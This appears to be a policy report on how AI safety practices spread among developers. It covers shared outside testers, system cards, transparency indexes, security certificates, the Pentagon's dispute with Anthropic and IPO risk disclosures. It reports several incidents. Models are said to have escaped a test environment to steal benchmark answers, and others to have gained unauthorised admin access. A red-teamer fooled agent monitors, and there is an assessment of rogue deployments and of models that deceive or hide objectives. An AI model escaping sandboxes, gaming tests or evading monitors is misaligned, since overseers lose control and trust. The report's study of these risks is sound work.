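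Far fewer staff appear to move between American and Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not compete with American companies for the same talent. Some senior researchers have moved. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, but both are known for making models more capable, not for safety work. Chinese engineers can still read the public red-teaming papers, but they would miss unwritten knowledge, such as how long a developer should keep testing before it trusts a reassuring result.

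### Staff who protest or resign

Employees can also change a developer's practices from inside. In June 2026, the researchers Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced within days of each other that they were leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday (Kahn 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*). Neither man had given safety as a reason for leaving, but a company whose share price can fall after two resignations has reason to listen when hundreds of employees sign a statement.

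They did so the next month, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they stole the answers to the benchmark they were taking. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026).

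A petition is weak evidence of pressure on a company's leader if that leader also signed it. The petition is better evidence that senior staff at rival companies see the danger in the same way, and its signatories did not ask any of those companies to act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might be necessary but that no developer could risk starting one alone.

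Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 7 September was closer to a protest. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Two serving team leaders at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training that summer, partly because of the July statement. OpenAI nonetheless began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

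The clearest change to testing came within about a week of Coxon's post. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Associated Press). The resignation probably affected the timing, but the practice had already begun, since a METR employee had spent three weeks working inside Anthropic that spring.

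OpenAI was also legally required to make another apparent concession to its critics. On 9 September, it appointed Paul Christiano to the board of its non-profit foundation. OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it had about six weeks left to do so, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Public anger may still have influenced whom OpenAI chose and when.

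### One tester, several rivals

Developers that compete for staff and customers often hand their models to the same outsiders.

| Tester | What it is | Developers it has worked with |
|---|---|---|
| METR | American non-profit | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Apollo Research | London organisation that tests whether models deceive | OpenAI and Anthropic, among others |
| AI Security Institute | British government body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others |
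| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government body | OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements of May 2026 |

CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Although the arrangement is voluntary, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what the models themselves can do. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The change of government therefore altered the terms of testing at both labs without any change in the law.

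Labs that share a tester end up with similar methods, partly because good tests are expensive to build. METR writes a set of software tasks once, times skilled people on them, and runs every client's model on the same set. Its results appear in competing companies' system cards in the same unit, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The British and American AI safety institutes went further in late 2024 and jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

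Testers also carry procedures from one client to the next. Early in 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff invited a METR researcher to attack the monitors, the software that watches Anthropic's AI agents for misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving model for three weeks and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. About seven months later, in October, METR's *Updates* announced the results of the same exercise at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. That exercise also lasted three weeks and found new weaknesses, and someone from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, took part.

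Testers can carry methods between labs while keeping each lab's information confidential. METR sorts information into six levels, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's model they are testing (METR, 2026). Those rules protect facts about a model, but METR publishes its methods and gives away Hawk, its software for running large-scale tests, which at least one government unit uses.

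If METR's tasks miss a dangerous ability, they miss it for every client, and matching results from five developers may look like five independent confirmations. The similarity in testing also makes it harder to tell whether a law led to a practice. METR has a paid contract to advise the EU's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A developer may adopt a test because METR proposed it, and the AI Office may later expect that test for the same reason.

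### What access costs the tester

Refusing payment from AI companies does not make a tester fully independent of them. METR is funded by donations, accepts none from employees of leading AI companies, and takes no payment from the companies themselves. But it accepts a significant amount of free use of their models, and it depends on developers for access, which they can withdraw.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside assessment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and ask about monitoring. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public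 report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

The companies had other protections. Any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers therefore learn about the four companies as a group but not which one was worst, which is the information most likely to make one of them improve.

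Other testers work under terms that outsiders can seldom see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes individually negotiated contracts under which developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Its proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, imposing a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors, and paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The waiting period would also slow the exchange of staff that has helped spread testing methods. Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

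Some tests change a product. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further before launch and published Apollo's advice in the system card. But Apollo Research (2026) has since warned that outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access.

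Employee-like access could address that complaint, though the developer would still decide who gets it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until the companies make their commitments concrete and public, the arrangement will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to a few powerful companies from one country agreeing on standards for everybody. His objection also applies to shared testers, because a method that suits the largest developers can become the norm for companies that had no part in choosing it.

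### Cards that came late or never

If professional norms keep developers publishing system cards, a missing card should embarrass the developer's own staff and their peers elsewhere. Four lapses show how much effect that embarrassment has.

| Release | What was missing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | No model card at launch | Short card on 16 April, fuller one on 28 April |
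| OpenAI, GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No system card | None; some results on a public web page in May |
| xAI, Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | No model card at launch | Card on 20 August |
| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think update, 12 February 2026 | No new published risk evaluation | Card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later |

Google explained the first delay by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release, although anyone could use it. Journalists and watchdogs complained, and the card appeared while Google still described the model as a preview. Their criticism is the most likely reason Google did not wait longer. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card, and no one made it reverse that decision. The results it published in May covered areas such as harmful requests and factual errors, but did not give the full account of testing that a system card does.

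xAI's lapse drew criticism from employees of its competitors, including Boaz Barak at OpenAI and Samuel Marks at Anthropic, the same Marks who later supported Coxon. The card followed six weeks after the launch. By then xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, so peer criticism wasn't the only pressure. The EU's legal duties were not yet an immediate one, since models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

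The Deep Think case was about what counts as a new model. Google has promised new evaluations whenever an update brings a "material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, when the Midas Project asked Google about this, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests, which it did not publish. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on it all along, which would mean the public had used an undocumented model for seven days.

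That gap ended because of the normal release schedule, and there is no sign that the watchdog's questions ended it. By then, SB 53's reporting duty had applied for six weeks. The duty also covers substantially modified models, so the dispute about product names had become a possible legal question.

A system card published on time can reveal a different kind of lapse. In the introduction to its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that its framework called for. On page 29, it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, and they could do so in detail because OpenAI had published the passage. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute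 before a model ships.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure more broadly, scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from training data to how a developer handles complaints.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
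| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributed part of that year's rise in scores to the index itself, because the researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports and the companies disclosed information they had never published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the gain had disappeared. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost 6 points or fewer.

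The drop in the mean overstates how much transparency declined. The 2025 edition added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without them the mean would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The researchers also changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report is a better guide to the trend because it does not depend on the indicators. It fell from 74 percent of those approached in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic was among the companies that stopped submitting reports.

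Companies now customarily publish system cards, but the most useful contents remain optional. Most companies publish extensive evaluations of their main models, though often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, the standard tests for such qualities as fairness.

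Anthropic and OpenAI disclose very similar information. Anthropic satisfies almost every indicator that OpenAI does, and some that OpenAI doesn't. Their shared origin may be the reason, but Amazon and Google have no shared origin and also make very similar disclosures, so having similar businesses may be enough. These four companies and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a conspicuously low score and see little reward for a high one. DeepSeek and Alibaba also ranked in the middle despite their limited staff ties to American companies, which is evidence against staff movement as the main cause of what developers disclose.

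The scores were only weakly related to law in 2025, before the EU could impose fines. Signatories of the EU's code scored slightly higher than other companies. The scores were much more strongly related to the kind of customers a company had. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78 points, against 36 for the middle group.

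## Security: what customers ask for and what they do not

The high scores of companies that sell to businesses suggest that customers can push developers towards good practice without a law. Security is a good test of that idea because developers guard both their customers' data and their models' weights. Customers suffer directly if their data leaks, but they may not notice if someone steals the weights.

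### Certificates and questionnaires

A bank that lets its staff paste client records into a chatbot can't inspect the developer's computers, so it asks for evidence from someone who has inspected them. Business customers usually ask for one or more of four documents.

| Document | What it shows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company's controls over customers' data meet criteria written by the American accountants' institute | An independent accounting firm |
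| ISO 27001 | The company manages information security in the way an international standard requires | A certification body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages the development and use of AI in the way a 2023 standard requires | A certification body |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service is secure enough for US federal agencies, at a low, moderate or high level | Independent assessors and the government |

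These documents spread mainly through procurement questionnaires. Before signing a contract, a large buyer sends the seller questions, sometimes hundreds, about who can read the buyer's data, how soon it would hear of a breach and which suppliers are involved. A seller that has paid for a SOC 2 report can attach it to every later questionnaire instead of writing many of the answers again.

Companies then pass these questions on to their own suppliers, because SOC 2 and ISO 27001 both call for supplier checks. For example, the software company HubSpot builds its Breeze agents only on OpenAI's models, so it needs an answer from OpenAI before it can tell a customer where the customer's data goes.

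Some of this demand comes from laws that bind the customer. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets a company give personal data only to processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. American health privacy law puts similar duties on hospitals. A developer may therefore get a SOC 2 report to win a contract from a customer that wants the report to satisfy a regulator. These certificates are thus a weaker example of pure market pressure, although none of these laws was written for AI models.

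### Thirty agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers had published about 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. Five of the 30 had no documented compliance standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Ten had no documented safety framework, though the index counted even Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI as one. Certificates were more common than safety frameworks, as one would expect if customers ask for certificates.

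Five of the agents came from companies incorporated in China. Only one of the five had a documented compliance standard, and only one had a safety framework. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was the developer in both cases. Only one of the 25 agents from elsewhere therefore lacked a compliance standard, while at least six lacked a safety framework. Four of those 25 came from companies incorporated in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands, so at least three of the four had a compliance standard. A shared pool of international business customers explains this pattern better than home law does.

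Staufer and colleagues warn that the Chinese companies may comply with standards without publishing the fact. The study used only public information and whatever companies told the researchers, and just four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents available only in Mandarin, so a language barrier is unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of public documents. A more likely explanation is that developers selling mostly within China have less reason to advertise an American accountant's report, and their customers may instead ask for proof under China's own graded system for protecting computer networks.

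The index also shows that business customers ask little about other risks. It has eight safety fields for each agent, on topics such as test results and outside testing.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Chat assistants | 12 | 44% |

The agents built for businesses had the least published safety information. Their developers mostly treat safety as compliance and data protection, and often leave customers to set up guardrails. HubSpot, for instance, states that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but publishes neither the method nor the results. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers published no results from their own safety tests.

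These figures are compatible with the high scores of business sellers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index because the two indexes measure different things. The Transparency Index awards many of its points for information a corporate buyer would want, such as the source of training data, while the safety fields in the Agent Index cover what an agent might do wrong. The companies also differ, since most sellers of business agents use another company's model and may assume that its developer has done the testing. Even so, a buyer that asked for test results on the agent itself should have been able to get some developers to publish them, and few have.

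### Who pays for a stolen model

If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer's customers could carry on as before, because the service would still work and their documents aren't normally in the stolen file. The developer would lose some of its lead over competitors. The worst harm could fall on people who had never dealt with the company, such as the victims of a cyberattack launched with a copy that had no filters. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It falls on neither the buyer nor the seller, so neither has enough reason to spend money on preventing it.

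Developers have their own reason to protect weights, because the weights are worth a great deal to competitors. Some of the measures that protect weights also protect customer data, such as logging who opens which file and removing access when an employee leaves. Customer demand can therefore explain basic weight security, but not the far more expensive protection needed to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

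Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND named these degrees of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to intercepting hardware, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
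| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

An attacker at SL5, the top level, has a thousand times the budget of one at SL3. A company can reach the lower levels with good corporate security, but the upper levels require measures that slow research, such as severe limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

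### Stated targets and actual security

Most safety frameworks promise some form of weight security, but few developers commit to a specific RAND security level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is the most explicit, recommending SL2 for a model that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. Anthropic and xAI instead name the attackers they aim to stop. For xAI, this is "a motivated non-state actor". Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most capable states, which puts it near SL3. OpenAI's framework from the same year lists types of control, such as access limits and outside audits, without specifying a level.

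Almost none of the security targets that developers had to meet in 2025 required protection against state attackers. Low customer demand could explain this, and so could the difficulty of reaching SL4 and SL5, the security levels meant to stop such attackers. The two explanations are hard to separate while nobody knows how to build SL5 at a reasonable cost.

There are only rough estimates of which security levels developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker added that no company states this publicly, so the estimate is one specialist's guess. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research know-how and says that most leading developers "might already be implementing" what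 the lower levels require.

In May 2025, shortly before first applying its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic revised the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access or skill. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but the standard it met was narrower than the one it had previously published, and there is no sign that customers objected.

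Even a customer that cared about weight security would have trouble writing it into a contract. Accounting firms issue thousands of SOC 2 reports, but no established body certifies developers at SL3 or SL4. Specialists published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* only in 2026. If auditors adopt such standards, customers that want weight security could easily add a line about it to their questionnaires.

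Securing model weights also leaves research methods exposed. A company can isolate the file that holds its weights, but RAND counts 44 ways for research methods to leak, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough. Staff who move between developers spread good testing habits, but they also take with them what they know about building models.

### A customer that wanted fewer safeguards

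The US government has the strictest security demands of any customer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top-secret work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 it gained authorisation at FedRAMP's high level. The following month the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained more than 400 pages of these contracts and related papers through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

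In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on how the military could use its model, Claude, and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

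On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met with Anthropic on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. three days later to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

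Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within days, departments including the Treasury and Veterans Affairs had cut off access. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, while the contract in dispute was worth at most $200 million.

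The courts have split. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August, finding that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its terms as sabotage.

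Lin's ruling helps separate customer pressure from state power. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. No ordinary customer could ban other companies from dealing with Anthropic, and she treated that ban as an exercise of sovereign power. Any company watching the dispute faced both kinds of pressure at once, so its decision to accept the Pentagon's terms isn't evidence of customer demand alone.

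### What the rivals signed

OpenAI reached an agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Two months later, Google accepted terms that Axios described as more permissive than OpenAI's (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Many military uses, with a list of exceptions | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
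| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | System "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | System "not intended for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight |
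| Control of safety filters | Limited monitoring that could not intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

The entries for OpenAI come from contract language the company published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The entries for Google come from reporting by The Information, quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Under its contract, Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions.

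Anthropic had the firmest contract wording but little means of enforcing it, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not change or switch off a model once the military had it. OpenAI accepted looser wording and argues that it got stronger protection in return. It says its models run only in the cloud, behind its own filters, with its own cleared staff involved. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Outsiders can compare the contracts but cannot see what happens on a classified network, so the usual gap between documents and conduct is especially hard to examine.

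On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was the only large American developer negotiating with the Pentagon that had refused such terms. The Pentagon, a single buyer, had brought its suppliers to much the same terms less than four months after Hegseth's order, without Congress passing a statute on the subject. Those terms were looser than the ones Anthropic had worked under for two years.

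The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work too. Anthropic had already shortened its own list of restrictions, and the dispute was about the two that remained.

Consumers pushed the other way. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI announced its deal, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT. OpenAI then published parts of the contract and took questions from the public, and on 2 March it announced the added language on surveillance. The backlash probably helped bring about both the disclosure and the new wording, but it did not undo the agreement.

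The Pentagon also needed time to do without Anthropic. Its technology chief said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's products. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos in the spring, while the government was defending its ban in court. A developer is freer to refuse a customer when nobody else can match its model, and a smaller competitor might not have survived the same threat.

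Civilian purchasing nearly followed the military's example. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden a supplier's safety policies. According to another law firm, Jenner & Block, a revised version in June dropped the licence and a ban on refusals based on a supplier's policies. If the March draft had been adopted, every developer selling to a federal agency would have faced the Pentagon's demand in an ordinary purchase contract.

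Customer demand explains the spread of security certificates well, because a data leak would hurt the buyer, who can ask an auditor for proof. It explains little of what developers do to keep model weights from foreign states, because the people who would be harmed aren't party to the contract. Customer demand can also spread weaker practices from one developer to the next when a powerful buyer sees a safeguard as a defect.

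## Investors: what share prospectuses disclose about safety

Investors could make safety a condition of funding developers. Most of their terms are private, but a company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus describing its business, its owners and the risks that could cost investors money. Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax published theirs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains its prospectus for a listing on the American exchange Nasdaq.

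### Three prospectuses

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, the section that lists what could go wrong. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devotes 38 pages to them, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's section is more than four times as long as Meta's was when Meta went public, based on word counts in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

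| | Anthropic, October 2026 | Zhipu, December 2025 | MiniMax, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent risks | Human extinction, models that escape control, weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance states | Competition, outdated models, dependence on other companies' computers | Deepfakes and fraud, self-harm by users, cyberattacks, models that deceive |
| What it tells investors about safety | A trust that elects most of the board; outside evaluators inside the company | A low rate of invented answers; models that run on the customer's own machines | Leading developers keep investing in alignment and safety features |
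| Law | Dispute with the Pentagon, possible nationalisation, sweeping rules after any developer's accident | Changing Chinese AI rules | Copyright suit for up to $75 million, liability for harm to users, export controls |

Some of the risks Anthropic warns about have already occurred. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and one used a password it had found to become an administrator and change settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also warned that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects that its ability to measure alignment may decline because models have become better at hiding their objectives.

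MiniMax's warnings overlap with Anthropic's more than the companies' home laws would suggest. MiniMax told investors that advanced models might develop unanticipated abilities, such as strategic planning or deception, and that competitive pressure could make harmful outcomes more likely. Both companies may have seen the same danger, or their lawyers may have borrowed from the same earlier filings, as lawyers commonly do.

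Zhipu promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, and MiniMax joined the pledge in February 2025. In September 2026, eight months after both companies listed, Zhu counted twelve developers with a framework, and neither company was among them. MiniMax was therefore able to warn shareholders about deceptive models and list successfully without keeping its promise.

Critics of Anthropic's filing disagree with its emphasis more than its facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second prospectus covering risks to everyone else. A prospectus lists risks to shareholders, so even a catastrophe appears in it as something that could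 "adversely affect our business".

### Why companies tell the truth in a prospectus

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus contains an untrue or misleading statement of an important fact, and the company usually can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith. Hong Kong law also makes the people responsible for a prospectus liable for untrue statements in it. The public has no comparable right to sue developers over a misleading safety framework, so a prospectus is better evidence of what a company believes than a safety framework is.

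Securities law also encourages companies to warn about too much, because an investor who was warned has a weaker case if they sue. A long list of risks is therefore a poor measure of candour. But in a case against Facebook, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue over a risk that the company had described as hypothetical when it had already happened. That precedent gave Anthropic a legal reason to mention the unauthorised access instead of writing only that such an incident "could" occur.

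Outspoken staff make it legally riskier for a company to disclose too little. Before Anthropic's filing became public, the news site The State of AI pointed out that Evan Hubinger's public estimate of extinction risk would contradict the filing if it understated the danger. Professional norms and securities law reinforced each other here, because Hubinger's candour mattered more once shareholders could sue.

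Outsiders can also check how the warnings changed between drafts. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, but American rules require a company to publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

The pressure to disclose comes from the law of the place where a company raises money, so Zhipu, which is based in Beijing, must follow Hong Kong's rules for its prospectus. Prospectus rules govern what a company tells investors, so they can make disclosures similar without making safety practices similar. For example, Anthropic can lawfully tell investors that its models may improve faster than its safety measures and still release them.

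### Owners with stakes in several developers

One argument for expecting investors to favour safety is that many of them own stakes in several developers. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

Suppose an accident at one developer would cost its shareholders $100 billion and a rival's shareholders $60 billion. An investor with 10 percent of the first company alone would lose $10 billion. An investor with 10 percent of both would lose $16 billion and should be willing to pay up to 60 percent more to prevent the accident. Shared ownership also makes caution cheaper. If one developer delays a model and its customers go to the rival, an investor in both recovers part of the lost revenue. But if the accident also did a trillion dollars of damage to the public, neither investor would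 have to pay for that damage as a shareholder.

Among the shared owners, Amazon and Google have the largest stakes in Anthropic. Their combined economic interest would be about 28.4 percent after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The table's other entries show stakes or investments as the companies announced them, and later funding rounds have changed some of the percentages.

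| Investor | Stakes in developers | Other interests in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic; up to $50 billion in OpenAI (February 2026) | Own models; rents out computing power |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic; shares in SpaceX, bought in 2015 | Own models; rents out computing power |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); up to $5 billion in Anthropic (November 2025) | Own models; rents out computing power |
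| Nvidia | $30 billion in OpenAI (February 2026); up to $10 billion in Anthropic (November 2025) | Own models; sells chips |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Each has invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax, directly or through affiliates | Own models; rent out computing power |

The last column weakens the argument. These owners also sell developers computing power for training, and Anthropic alone has about $750 billion in computing commitments. An industry-wide slowdown would reduce the risk to the owners' shares but also their sales. Google would lose less if only Anthropic slowed down, since some of Anthropic's customers would switch to Google's models.

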